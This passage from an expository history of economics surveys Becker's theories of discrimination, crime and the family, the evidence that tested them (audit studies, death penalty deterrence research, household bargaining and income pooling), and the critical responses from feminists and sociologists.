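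In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined how people used real meadows. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Anyone could count the cows, and the local official who fined violators kept half the money, so he had a good reason to check. In the example above, a $200 fine and an even chance of getting caught would cost a cheat $100 on average, more than the $85 gain.

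The villagers had changed the game, and the original model did not allow for that. Ostrom compared lasting arrangements like this one with others that had collapsed. In the lasting ones, the users usually had a say in the rules, somebody answerable to them kept watch, and penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders.

She also studied the problem in laboratory experiments with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker. Groups that could talk earned much more from the shared resource than groups that couldn't, even though under standard theory talking shouldn't help if nobody can enforce a promise.

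Törbel is a success, and we can't tell from successes alone how often villages manage this. But Ostrom did what Green and Shapiro had asked for. She started with a problem, used game theory where it helped, and paid attention when people didn't behave as it predicted. In 2009 she shared the Nobel prize in economics, although she had spent her career in political science.

### A subfield among others

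Hindmoor (2010), in *'Major Combat Operations Have Ended'?*, wrote that attitudes to rational choice had split political science in the 1990s, but that changes in how its supporters practised and defended it had since created more common ground.

Damiani's 2026 history puts the heyday of rational choice in the 1980s. The number of game theory articles in the leading political science journal seems to have peaked in the 1990s, and he thinks it would be hard to argue that formal models are central to the discipline today. He regards positive political theory as an established subfield whose border with economics is blurring. Economists, he says, have absorbed much of its more advanced mathematics under the name "political economy". His evidence for the peak comes from a 2008 publication, so it is better evidence that the boom ended than of what has happened since.

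Some of the theorists also changed what they wanted from the models. After the dispute with Green and Shapiro, Ordeshook recommended treating political science partly as engineering, using game theory to improve existing institutions without expecting to predict everything that will happen in them. Some economists now have a more modest goal for turnout models too. They start by assuming that *p* is zero, then study which kinds of people have a *D* larger than their *C*, and therefore whose preferences an election leaves out.

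## Did Becker's theories of discrimination and crime hold up?

Gary Becker published a theory of racial discrimination in 1957 and a theory of crime in 1968. Sociologists and criminologists had studied these subjects for decades, while economists had mostly ignored them. Both theories lead to testable predictions, such as which firms turn away Black applicants and whether heavier penalties prevent crime.

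### Prejudice as a price

Becker, in *The Economics of Discrimination*, treated prejudice as a taste that people will pay to satisfy. If Black workers earn a wage *w*, a prejudiced employer acts as if each one cost

*w*(1 + *d*)

where *d* measures how much the employer dislikes hiring them. An employer with no prejudice has a *d* of zero and looks only at the wage.

Suppose Black and white workers are equally productive, but white workers earn $20 an hour and Black workers earn $16. An employer with a *d* of 0.5 acts as if a Black worker cost $24 an hour, so it hires only white workers. An employer with a *d* of 0.1 acts as if the cost were $17.60, so it hires Black workers. If the more prejudiced employer has 100 staff who each work 2,000 hours a year, its taste for discrimination costs it $800,000 a year in extra wages.

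An unprejudiced competitor can undercut a firm that discriminates and take its customers. As such competitors grow, they hire more Black workers and bid up those workers' pay. Becker therefore predicted that competition would drive discrimination out of the market in the long run (summarised in Black, 1999, *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*). He also concluded that discrimination lowers the incomes of the group that practises it.

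In this model, the wage gap depends on more than average prejudice. Suppose 90 of a town's 100 employers would hire Black workers only at a discount. If the other ten have enough jobs for every Black worker in town, they compete for those workers, and Black and white workers earn the same. Otherwise, some Black workers must turn to prejudiced employers, and the discount those employers demand lowers wages for all Black workers in town. The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic* accordingly lists the number of minority workers and the amount of competition among the factors that matter.

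According to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*, Becker expected some discrimination to survive competition because customers can be prejudiced too. If diners avoid a restaurant with Black waiters, an unprejudiced owner loses money by hiring them.

The book's publisher says that economists, sociologists and psychologists all received it warmly, but according to a Macmillan economics textbook, economists did not. The textbook is easier to believe, because publishers have an incentive to describe their books' reception favorably.

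### Arrow's objection

The economist Kenneth Arrow saw that the long-run prediction of Becker's theory was also a problem for it. Black workers had earned less than white workers for generations. If firms could save $800,000 a year by ignoring race, those that did should have outcompeted the rest long ago, and the wage gap should have closed.

Economists have suggested several reasons why the wage gap might not close, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two. Kerwin Charles and Jonathan Guryan pointed out in 2008 that a prejudiced owner who sells the firm has to find other work, perhaps alongside Black colleagues. Such an owner may prefer to keep the firm and accept lower profits. In other models, finding a job takes time. If many employers refuse to hire Black workers, a Black applicant who turns down an offer may wait a long time for another, so even an unprejudiced employer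 can pay Black workers less.

Arrow and Edmund Phelps also developed a rival theory, statistical discrimination, which doesn't need prejudice. An employer can't see exactly how good an applicant is, and so fills the gap with what the employer believes about the applicant's group. A simple version is

estimate = *r* × test score + (1 − *r*) × group average

where *r* is the reliability of the test, between 0 and 1. Suppose two applicants both score 70, the test has a reliability of 0.5, and the employer believes that their groups average 60 and 50. The employer rates one applicant at 65 and the other at 60, although their scores are identical.

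If the employer is right about the averages, this behaviour is profitable and competition won't remove it. It is still unfair to the second applicant, and American law forbids it. An employer who is wrong about the averages loses money, much as a prejudiced employer does in Becker's model.

Discrimination can also cause the differences in average skill between groups. Anderson, Fryer and Holt (2005) describe models in which workers who expect employers to reject them don't bother to acquire skills. Employers then find fewer skilled people in that group, which confirms what they believed. This can happen even if the two groups start out identical.

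Sociologists generally use a wider definition of discrimination. *How Economists and Sociologists See Racial Discrimination Differently* (Conversable Economist, 2020) explains that they count different treatment by race whether or not anyone is prejudiced or intends it. A manager who reads Black applicants' CVs a little faster without noticing is discriminating in this sense. This manager doesn't fit very well into Becker's model, where the employer knows his preference and pays to act on it, or Arrow's, where the employer makes a calculation.

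### 83,000 job applications

Researchers can measure discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that are alike except for the names. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2004. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues reviewed recent American experiments in a 2017 paper and found that white applicants typically got 36 percent more callbacks than Black applicants.

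Most of these experiments sampled advertised jobs, so they revealed little about particular companies. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters studied 108 of the largest. Between 2019 and 2021 they sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs, aiming for 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county. Each job was to get eight applications, in pairs sent a day or two apart. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name, chosen at random. They then waited 30 days to see whether the employer phoned, emailed or texted.

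Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the white applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black applicants, so a Black applicant would need to send about 109 applications to get as many replies as a white applicant gets from 100. The gap is smaller than in most earlier experiments, perhaps because very large firms discriminate less.

Employers were probably responding to the race a name suggested rather than the social class. Kline and colleagues found no clear differences in contact rates among the Black names or among the white ones.

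Discrimination varied widely between firms. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost, while the fifth that discriminated least accounted for under 5 percent. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce at most about one false positive among them. They later published the companies' names.

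The experiment is evidence against Becker's prediction that competition would drive out discrimination in the long run. More than sixty years after his book, and more than fifty after the Civil Rights Act banned racial discrimination in hiring, some of the country's biggest companies still treated applicants differently by race. Nobody ran this experiment in 1957, so competition may have reduced discrimination since then, but it hasn't eliminated it. The experiment also doesn't measure wages. In Becker's model, Black and white workers could earn the same while some firms still discriminated, provided Black workers could find enough jobs elsewhere.

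Becker's prediction about profits holds up better. Companies with higher profits per employee had smaller racial gaps, as one would expect if prejudice reduces profits. The gaps were also larger in industries where staff deal with the public, which fits his account of prejudiced customers. The estimated gap averaged 4 percentage points among car dealers and related businesses, and about 1 point among banks.

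These are only correlations, and a well-run company might be both more profitable and more careful about hiring. The strongest predictor of a small racial gap was centralised hiring, which the researchers measured by how few phone numbers a company used to call applicants back. They suggest that company rules may leave less to the judgement of individual managers. Becker's model does little to explain this, because it treats the firm as a single employer with a single taste.

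The experiment can't distinguish prejudice from statistical discrimination, and Kline and colleagues didn't try to. They measured different treatment "however motivated", which is closer to the sociologists' definition of discrimination. The 2020 review *Race Discrimination*, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, found substantial evidence that discrimination exists in the American labour market and criminal justice system. Economists know much less about how much discrimination contributes to the overall gap between Black and white Americans. Fewer callbacks for entry-level jobs account for only a small part of that gap.

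### Large fines and few inspectors

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, argued that criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motivation. A person commits an offence if it offers more expected satisfaction, or "utility", than any other use of the same time. The expected utility of an offence is

*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

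where *Y* is the gain from the offence, *p* the chance of conviction, *f* the penalty converted into money, and *U* the satisfaction a given amount brings.

A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average amount of money, so the formula shrinks to *Y* − *pf*. Only the product of *p* and *f* then matters. Suppose a builder can save $80 by dumping a load of rubble by the road, and the town can catch more dumpers by hiring more inspectors:

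| Chance of conviction | Fine | Average penalty | Yearly cost of inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 | $100 | $500,000 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $100 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $100 | $10,000 |

A risk-neutral builder won't dump the rubble under any of these policies, because the average penalty is always more than $80. The last policy costs the town far less than the others. By the same logic, the town could spend even less with a tiny chance of an enormous fine.

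Becker derived this result from the total loss that crime causes:

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *b* × *p* × *f* × *O*

Here *O* is the number of offences, *D* the net harm they do, and *C* the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is society's loss from punishment. For a fine, *b* is about zero, because somebody else receives the money. For prison it is greater than one, because the prisoner loses years of freedom and taxpayers also pay for guards.

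Halving *p* and doubling *f* leaves *pf* unchanged, so risk-neutral offenders commit the same number of offences. The harm from crime and the cost of punishment stay the same, while the cost of policing falls. If everyone were risk-neutral, society should therefore keep lowering *p* towards zero and raising *f*. Becker thought this helped explain why England and America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely.

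Few governments would want to take this literally. Most builders can't pay a fine of a million dollars, and courts sometimes convict the wrong person. Stigler argued in 1970 that penalties also need to rise with the seriousness of the crime. If kidnapping already carries the maximum penalty, a kidnapper has no legal reason to spare the victim, who might later testify.

### Why certainty deters more

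Becker knew that people with experience of the courts disagreed with the risk-neutral result. They thought the chance of getting caught deters criminals more than the size of the punishment does. He quoted a British judge, Lord Shawness, who said that judges who worried about methods of punishment overrated how much those methods matter in preventing crime.

His explanation was that criminals like risk. A 1 in 10 chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10,000 both cost $100 on average, but someone who enjoys gambling prefers the second, so the larger, less likely penalty deters them less. For offenders like this, society shouldn't push *p* towards zero. Becker showed that under the best policy, they will usually earn less from crime on average, after punishment, than they could from legal work.

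This is clever, but it resembles Riker and Ordeshook's addition of citizen duty to the theory of voting, because Becker inferred the taste for risk from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. According to FindLaw's summary of his model, he assumed stable preferences partly so that economists couldn't explain away failed predictions as changes in taste. A better test would be to measure whether burglars take more risks than other people in the rest of their lives.

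Becker also cited two early studies of seven serious crimes across American states, by Smigel and by Isaac Ehrlich, who had helped him with the essay. The chance of conviction usually had more effect than the punishment. But studies like these need some caution, because Becker defined the chance of conviction, *p*, as convictions divided by offences. Suppose two states have the same number of burglaries and each convict 100 burglars, but police record 2,000 burglaries in one and only 1,000 in the other. The first state will appear to have twice the crime and half the chance of conviction, although the only difference is in how many burglaries the police recorded.

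Later reviewers have agreed with the judges. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist, concluded in 2017 that lengthening an already long sentence has a small deterrent effect, "possibly zero". The Death Penalty Information Center's *Report Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension Not Severity of Punishment* also quotes his view that punishment needn't be draconian, as long as it burdens the offender enough.

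This can be explained without a taste for risk. The simple model treats the penalty as a single number, *f*, but a prison sentence is served over years, and people care less about the distant future. Becker allowed for this when he defined the cost of prison, but it is easy to forget when reading the result about large penalties. For someone who cares 20 percent less about each year than about the year before, doubling a sentence from 10 years to 20 adds only about 11 percent to the penalty, while doubling the chance of conviction doubles the average penalty.

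The simple model also assumes that offenders know *p* and *f*. A teenager thinking about stealing a car may notice a police officer on the corner, but is unlikely to know that the legislature has raised the maximum sentence. An economist can add impatience and ignorance to the model, but then has to find out how impatient and ignorant offenders are.

Becker was dismissive of the existing research on crime and suggested that a useful theory could "dispense with special theories of anomie, psychological inadequacies, or inheritance of special traits". Anomie is the sociologists' term for a breakdown in shared norms. Economists adopted his approach with little argument, and in the 1980s the United States Sentencing Commission used economic analysis of crime in writing rules for federal judges. Criminologists also went on studying deterrence, but the factors Becker set aside still mattered. His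 own equation has a catch-all variable for everything other than *p* and *f* that affects a person's offences, such as income from honest work and willingness to break the law. Much of what sociologists study about crime would go into that variable.

### Eight lives per execution

The most famous application of Becker's theory of crime was to the death penalty. Before 1975 the leading researcher on the death penalty was the criminologist Thorsten Sellin, who compared murder rates in neighbouring American states. In *A Comparison of the Work of Thorsten Sellin and Isaac Ehrlich*, Baldus and Cole describe his work as the most prominent of many studies that found no measurable deterrent effect beyond that of life imprisonment.

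Ehrlich (1975) challenged this view in *The Deterrent Effect of Capital Punishment* with a more complex statistical method. He estimated from national figures for 1933 to 1969 that each additional execution may have prevented seven or eight murders. He qualified this result, but Fagan (2006) observes in *Death and Deterrence Redux* that it became a slogan about one execution saving eight innocent lives.

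Ehrlich's work had unusual influence because of its timing. The Supreme Court had struck down the existing death penalty laws in 1972. Robert Bork, then the government's chief lawyer at the Court and later the author of *The Antitrust Paradox*, cited Ehrlich's work to the justices, according to Donohue and Wolfers's *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate* (2006). In 1976 the Court upheld several new death penalty laws in *Gregg v. Georgia*. Justice Stewart wrote that there was no convincing evidence either way, then added that the death penalty was "undoubtedly" a significant deterrent for many murderers.

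The economists Peter Passell and John Taylor soon ran Ehrlich's model on the years 1935 to 1962 and found no deterrent effect. His estimate depended heavily on the years 1963 to 1969, when executions almost stopped, murders rose sharply, and a great deal else changed in America. In a paper for a 1978 National Research Council review, the economist Lawrence Klein and colleagues wrote that Ehrlich's "whole statistical story" lay in the coincidence of falling executions and rising murders, and that his theory and advanced methods added little.

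The review panel concluded that the research offered "no useful evidence" on whether the death penalty deters murder. It also found flaws in the older studies that had reported no effect, so its findings didn't support Sellin's view either.

Around 2000, economists tried again to estimate how many murders each execution prevents, using more data and newer methods. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) quotes one group's estimate of 18, give or take ten, and another's of about five. Donohue and Wolfers calculated that the estimates in a third study implied about 150. Joanna Shepherd, who coauthored the studies behind the figures of 18 and 150, told Congress in 2004 that there was a "strong consensus among economists" that capital punishment deters crime.

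There was no such consensus. Donohue and Wolfers, who are economists themselves, reanalysed the main studies and found that small changes in method produced very different results. They couldn't tell whether executions raised or lowered the number of murders. They also compared the United States with Canada, which has executed nobody since 1962, and found that the two countries' murder rates rose and fell almost together for decades. Murders rose in both countries after the 1972 ruling in the United States.

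Executions are so rare that any deterrent effect is hard to measure. In 2003 the United States had 16,503 homicides and executed 65 people, out of more than 3,000 on death row. If each execution really prevented eight murders, 65 would prevent 520, or about 3 percent of that year's total. Murder rates vary so much from year to year for other reasons that nobody could reliably detect an effect of this size, and better statistical methods can't make up for having so few executions to study.

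Becker's theory couldn't settle the matter, because it predicts that a worse penalty will deter more, if nothing else changes, but not by how much. Lawrence Katz, Steven Levitt and Ellen Shustorovich pointed out that the execution rate on death row was only twice the rate at which all American men die from accidents and violence. Some sociologists argued that executions might even cause murders, by making killing seem acceptable. Yet when three criminologists reported in 2009 that they had found no deterrent effect, Paul Rubin, an economist who had coauthored the estimate of 18 lives, replied that both the weight of the evidence and "the theoretical predictions" favoured deterrence. He was treating the theory's predictions as evidence for deterrence, although the data were supposed to test those predictions.

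In 2012 a second National Research Council committee again concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty increases murders, reduces them or has no effect, and it advised policymakers not to use them. None had accounted for the prison sentences that murderers would otherwise get, which may be longer in states that also execute people. Most also assumed that potential murderers knew the risk of execution, though researchers themselves couldn't agree on how to measure it, partly because states had executed only 15 percent of the people they had sentenced to death since 1976.

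Ehrlich stood by his work. He told The Christian Century that "a lot of murder is calculated" and that people do consider what might happen to them. This may well be true of some murderers, but the committee complained that nobody had studied how likely they thought those consequences were. It recommended studying this, and was somewhat more hopeful than the 1978 panel that better research could eventually give an answer.

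## How well did economics explain the family?

Becker also applied his method to births, marriages and housework, and brought the results together in *A Treatise on the Family* (1981). Economists had usually taken the household as given, treating it as a unit that earned an income and bought things. Becker wanted to explain why people form households, how many children they have and who stays at home with them. Feminist scholars attacked his answers, and other economists later rebuilt much of the theory.

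### Fewer and dearer children

When people get richer, they usually buy more of nearly everything. But as countries industrialised, families went from five or more children to about two, and richer couples had fewer than poorer ones. Becker suggested in 1960 that parents choose both how many children to have and how much to spend on each, which he called child "quality". If richer parents spend far more on each child, an extra child costs them more, so they may have fewer even if they want children as much as before.

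Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues, in *The economics of fertility*, a 2023 handbook chapter, set out a modern version. A parent who could earn *w* by working full time has *n* children. Each child takes a fraction *φ* of the parent's time and gets *e* units of schooling at price *p*. If *c* is the parent's own consumption, the budget is

*c* + *p·e·n* ≤ (1 − *φn*)·*w*

so each child costs *φw* + *pe*, the earnings given up plus the schooling. In this version parents devote a fixed share *s* of their potential earnings to children, which gives

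*n* = *s·w* / (*φw* + *pe*)

The table uses invented figures. Parents devote 40 percent of potential earnings to children, each child takes 10 percent of their time, and a child who gets *e* thousand dollars of schooling has skills of √(2 + *e*).

| Potential earnings | Total devoted to children | Earnings lost per child | Schooling per child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 | $0 | 4 |
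| $60,000 | $24,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | 3 |
| $120,000 | $48,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | 2.4 |

The richest parents devote three times as much to children as the poorest, but each child costs them five times as much. They buy more schooling because teachers charge everyone the same, while an hour of their own time costs them more in lost pay as their wage rises.

This model explains differences between families better than changes over time. When a whole country gets richer, teachers' wages rise too, and in the model the number of children stays the same. To explain a century of falling birth rates, economists have to add the plausible assumption that schooling became more valuable.

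Studies that isolate a rise in men's income usually find that it leads to more births, which gives Becker's approach some support. The baby boom is harder to explain this way, because births rose for more than a decade after the Second World War even though parents kept giving their children more schooling.

Economists did better with the baby boom once they separated mothers from fathers. If the wife has the lower wage and does all the childcare, and we ignore schooling, the formula becomes

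*n* = (*s*/*φ*) × (1 + husband's wage / wife's wage)

Suppose a couple devotes 30 percent of their potential income to children, and each child takes 30 percent of the wife's working time. If she earns half his wage, they have three children. As her wage approaches his, the number falls towards two. A raise for him has the opposite effect, because the couple can afford more children and none of his time goes into raising them.

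Doepke and coauthors argued in 2015 that American women who took jobs during the Second World War often kept them, which left younger women with worse job prospects and led them to marry and have children earlier. This account fits the much bigger baby booms in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand than in the neutral countries, although some of the evidence from American states is weaker.

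### A market for husbands and wives

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Marriage*, started from two assumptions. People marry only if they expect to be better off than they would be single, and they compete for mates, so economists can analyse marriage as a market. Married couples produce meals, companionship, love and, above all, their own children, and Becker added all of these into a single total. In his example, two men and two women could produce these totals:

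| | Fay | Gina |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 8 | 4 |
| Ed | 9 | 7 |

Ed and Fay would be the most productive couple, producing 9, but Dan and Gina would then produce only 4, for a total of 13. If Dan marries Fay and Ed marries Gina, the couples produce 8 and 7, for a total of 15. Becker showed that competition leads to the higher total. Suppose Dan and Fay divide their 8 into 3 for him and 5 for her, while Ed and Gina divide their 7 into 5 for him and 2 for her. Ed and Fay then have 10 between them and could produce only 9 together, so they have no reason to leave their spouses for each other. Neither do Dan and Gina, who have 5 between them and could produce only 4.

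The result depends on couples being able to divide what they produce however they like, which is easier with money than with love. It also assumes that everybody knows how each possible marriage would turn out, though Becker dropped this assumption later in the article.

Becker predicted that people would marry others like themselves when their traits reinforce each other, as intelligence might. Wages were the main exception. A high earner gains most from a spouse who loses little income by staying at home, so high earners should tend to marry low earners. The same reasoning explains why spouses specialise. If one earns much more than the other, the household produces most when the lower earner does all the housework.

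Marriage should therefore be less attractive where women's wages are closer to men's. Becker cited two studies that found fewer people were married in American states with higher relative wages for women. This is weak support, because women who don't marry may work more and earn more as a result. Becker still thought his approach did "certainly far better than any available alternative".

### The rotten kid theorem

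In another 1974 article, Becker described a family whose head cares about every member and gives each of them money. He argued that even selfish members of such a family will act in its common interest, and called this the rotten kid theorem. Bergstrom (2005) explains the argument and its exceptions in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*.

A father might have $100,000 and two selfish children, Tom and Jane, who earn $10,000 each. He keeps half of the family's total income and makes sure the children end up with a quarter each. Tom could take time off work to help with Jane's business, which would cost him $2,000 and earn her $6,000.

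| | Tom earns | Jane earns | Family total | Tom ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom doesn't help | $10,000 | $10,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Tom helps | $8,000 | $16,000 | $124,000 | $31,000 |

Tom doesn't care about Jane, but he helps her anyway, because their father makes up his loss and gives him a share of her gain. As long as each child ends up with more when the family total rises, a selfish child will want that total to be as large as possible.

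For this to work, the father has to hand out the money after the children have acted, and he has to give some to both of them. If Jane earned $80,000 and he gave her nothing, he could not pass her gains on to Tom. The children must also care only about how much money they can spend.

Bergstrom notes that the theorem fails in models that make "slight concessions toward realism". For example, Tom might value free time and enjoy money more when he has time to spend it. If he works less, an extra dollar now gives him more pleasure than it gives Jane, so his father may give him more money. Tom can then gain by being lazy, even though the family's total income falls.

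Saving causes a similar problem. If Tom expects help whenever he is short of money, he can spend his savings on a holiday this year and collect a bigger gift next year. The theorem can also fail badly when the family faces an either-or choice, such as whether to move to another city. Moving might raise the family's income but make Jane miserable, and her father might not give her enough to compensate.

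Bergstrom worked out how far the theorem can be stretched. Each child's satisfaction has to take the form

*u* = *A*(*a*) × *x* + *B*(*a*)

where *x* is the money the child can spend and *a* stands for everything the family members do. *B* can differ between children, so Tom may enjoy surfing and Jane may hate it. But *A*, the value of an extra dollar, has to be the same for all of them. Free time that makes money more enjoyable only for Tom breaks this condition.

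### "Guess whose?"

Becker thought the theorem could also cover a married couple in which one spouse earned much more than the other, with the lower earner, usually the wife, in the place of the kid. *The Calculus of Their Consent* (Robin 2014), a blog post on feminist criticism of Becker, quotes the economist Deirdre McCloskey's remark that the family in Becker's theory has "one utility function — guess whose?" Robin also rejected both halves of the idea that people are selfish in markets and altruistic at home.

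The feminist economist Barbara Bergmann was harsher. In *Becker's theory of the family*, Bergmann (1995) called some of Becker's conclusions preposterous and complained that such theories make existing institutions look benign. If a caring head of the household already shares everything sensibly, a government has little to improve. Nancy Folbre, another feminist economist, pointed out that economists had analysed the relations between landlords and tenants, and even between slaveowners and slaves, but had neglected those between men and women because they treated the household as a single agent.

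McCloskey's joke is a little unfair to Becker's article on marriage and fits his theory of the caring head much better. In the article, the husband and wife have separate interests, and Becker says that their shares depend on the supply of and demand for different kinds of mates. If women became scarcer, they could insist on a larger share.

Specialisation is harder to defend. In the model, a couple's wages determine who should stay at home, but employers may pay women less because they expect them to leave, and women may leave because they earn less. The couple's decision would then make sense for them but also help to keep women's wages low.

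Lazear defended Becker's family economics by pointing to its influence. He wrote in 1999 that ideas that had seemed "bizarre and almost comical" twenty years earlier had become standard, and that even sociologists had given some ground. His defense doesn't address Bergmann's or Folbre's criticism, because they were complaining about economists who had accepted those ideas.

### Bargaining between spouses

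Some economists had started to replace the single decision-maker before the *Treatise* came out. Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown in 1980, and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney in 1981, treated marriage as a bargain between two people who could each leave. How well each spouse would live after a divorce affects what that spouse can demand during the marriage.

Say a couple can live on $100,000 together. Apart, he would live as well as on $50,000 and she as well as on $30,000. Staying together gains them $20,000. A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, chooses the shares that maximise

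(his share − 50,000) × (her share − 30,000)

Here this means splitting the gain equally, so he gets $60,000 and she gets $40,000. If the government moves a $4,000 allowance from him to her, whether or not they are married, their joint income stays the same. But apart he would now have $46,000 and she would have $34,000, so under the bargain he gets $56,000 and she gets $44,000.

By the same arithmetic, specialisation can weaken a wife's bargaining position. Suppose she gives up her job and the couple's total rises to $110,000, but after some years at home she could live on her own only as well as $20,000 would allow. Splitting the gain equally now gives him $70,000 and her $40,000, so the household's extra $10,000 all goes to him. She has no reason to agree unless he can promise her a bigger share in advance and she can hold him to it.

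These models require economists to guess what each spouse would do if bargaining broke down. Divorce is one possibility, but the couple might also stay married and stop cooperating. Pierre-André Chiappori's "collective" model, which he developed in 1988 and 1992, avoids the guess. It assumes only that the couple reach an outcome that is efficient in the strict sense. In a simple version, they act as if they maximised

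*μ* × her satisfaction + (1 − *μ*) × his satisfaction

where *μ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of her wishes. If *μ* never changed, this would be the single decision-maker again. Chiappori let it depend on things like each spouse's income.

Data could still refute the collective model. Suppose two reforms, one to divorce law and one to child allowances, affect a couple's purchases only by changing *μ*. If the first raises spending on her shoes twice as much as on her coats, the second must also change spending on her shoes twice as much as on her coats. Martin Browning and Chiappori tested the theory on household data in 1998 and found that the collective model fitted couples better than the model of a single decision-maker. But Chiappori kept Becker's assumption that families are efficient, which is doubtful for couples who hide money from each other or spend it on legal disputes with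 each other.

### Who gets the child benefit?

If a household behaves like one person, only its total income should affect what it buys. Economists call this income pooling. It is hard to test by comparing couples in which the wives earn different amounts, because a wife who earns more may also need more clothes for work.

A better test came in the late 1970s, when the British government replaced tax relief for children, which had mostly increased fathers' take-home pay, with a child benefit paid to mothers. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) compares what families bought before and after the change, using the government's Family Expenditure Survey. It looks at clothes because one can usually tell who they are for, which is harder with food or heating. If families pooled their income, moving the money from one parent to the other should have made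 no difference to what they bought. But families shifted their spending towards women's and children's clothes and away from men's.

This was strong evidence against pooling only if nothing else was changing what people spent on clothes. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, repeated the analysis and found that relative spending on women's clothes had also risen among childless couples, who got no child benefit. Perhaps women's clothes were becoming more popular. Hotchkiss concluded that the data couldn't rule out either bargaining or pooling. A 2008 study of the reform covered a much wider range of goods and again found that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense. This time, childless couples showed no similar shift.

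A second British reform, in 2003, gave economists another chance to study family spending. Working families had usually received tax credits for low earners through the father's wages. The government then began paying much of the money directly to the main carer, and in October 2003 women received 87 percent of these payments to couples. In *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, Fisher (2015) compared changes in spending between families where the man was in the lowest-paid quarter and families where he was in the middle half, which were less affected by the reform.

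The poorer families spent more on toys, games and musical instruments, and less on gambling. The largest effects were on things that everyone in the household uses, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit went to children. The families also spent less on maintenance payments, which typically support a man's children from an earlier marriage, so some children may have been worse off. Clothing would have been a poor measure because 62 percent of Fisher's households reported no spending on men's clothes.

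Most studies elsewhere also find evidence against income pooling, though Fisher mentions one that found pooling in Brazil. *Testing the Income Pooling Hypothesis* (Beznoska 2023) broadly rejected perfect pooling in Germany. Couples may still share some of their money, since even a small effect of who receives it is enough to reject the strict theory.

Economists have also adapted the clothing test to measure inequality at home. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) uses spending on men's and women's clothes to estimate how much of a couple's total spending benefits the woman. Folbre had complained that economists ignored this kind of inequality, and a theory with a single decision-maker gave them no reason to measure it.

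### Countries where women work and have children

Later data raised a different problem for the older fertility models. In the 1970s, rich countries where more women worked had lower birth rates, as one would expect if children cost mothers their wages. Doepke and colleagues report that the correlation between women's employment and fertility across 22 countries went from about −0.5 in 1980 to about 0.75 a decade later. It then weakened somewhat but was still positive in the data they collected in 2021. Average income and fertility were also negatively correlated across these countries until the mid-1980s, and positively correlated from 1987.

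In 1999 Lazear wrote that to reduce fertility it was important to raise women's wages. By then, birth rates had for about a decade been higher in the rich countries where more women worked. This correlation shows that the cost of a mother's time no longer explains the main differences in birth rates between rich countries. It doesn't show that jobs lead women to have more children, since countries differ in many other ways. Lazear's advice may still be right for poorer countries, where the older pattern largely survives.

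The pattern also changed within countries. In the United States in 1980, women had fewer children at each higher level of education. In later data, white women with postgraduate degrees had somewhat more children than those with only a college degree, while Black women still had fewer children the more education they had. There was a similar rise among the most educated women in France and Germany, but not in Italy and Spain.

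Sociologists spotted the change early. The oldest study of it that Doepke and colleagues cite is a 1996 one by the sociologists Ronald Rindfuss and Karin Brewster. Economists were writing about it by 2002, and then tried to identify what made it easier to combine a career with children. They now emphasise public childcare, fathers who do more at home, social approval of working mothers, and flexible jobs.

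Part of Becker's theory can still hold, as childcare shows. If a child takes 30 percent of a mother's working time, a raise from $40,000 to $60,000 increases the child's cost in lost earnings from $12,000 to $18,000. But if a nursery does the work for $12,000, the raise leaves the cost unchanged and gives the family more money. The parents still compare costs and benefits, as Becker assumed, but the mother's higher wage may now lead them to want more children instead of fewer.

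The newer models also drop the assumption that couples agree. Doepke and Fabian Kindermann used surveys from eleven rich countries that asked people whether they and their partners wanted a baby now. Many couples disagreed, especially those who already had a child. In countries where fathers did little of the childcare, couples disagreed more and had fewer children. A model with a single decision-maker cannot represent such disagreements, but in a bargaining model a woman may refuse another child because she expects to do most of the childcare.

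## How did sociologists respond?

Once economists had theories of crime, discrimination and marriage, some sociologists fought back by studying markets and companies, which they had mostly left to economists. Others, led by James Coleman at the University of Chicago, took up rational choice theory themselves.

### Whom to trust in business

Mark Granovetter made the best-known reply to the economists in *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985). He thought economists pictured people as too isolated. In their models, buyers and sellers are strangers who care only about the price. Older sociologists had made the opposite mistake and pictured people as too obedient, following rules they had absorbed from their class or culture. The economist James Duesenberry joked that economics is about how people make choices, while sociology is about how "they don't have any choices to make".

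Granovetter noticed that in both pictures, people pay little attention to the particular people they are dealing with. The isolated person calculates alone, and the obedient person follows rules learned long ago. He argued that economic behaviour depends on people's personal relations, and he called this dependence "embeddedness". Followers of the economic historian Karl Polanyi had already said this about older societies. They thought modern markets had largely broken free of such relations, but Granovetter thought these markets were still full of them.

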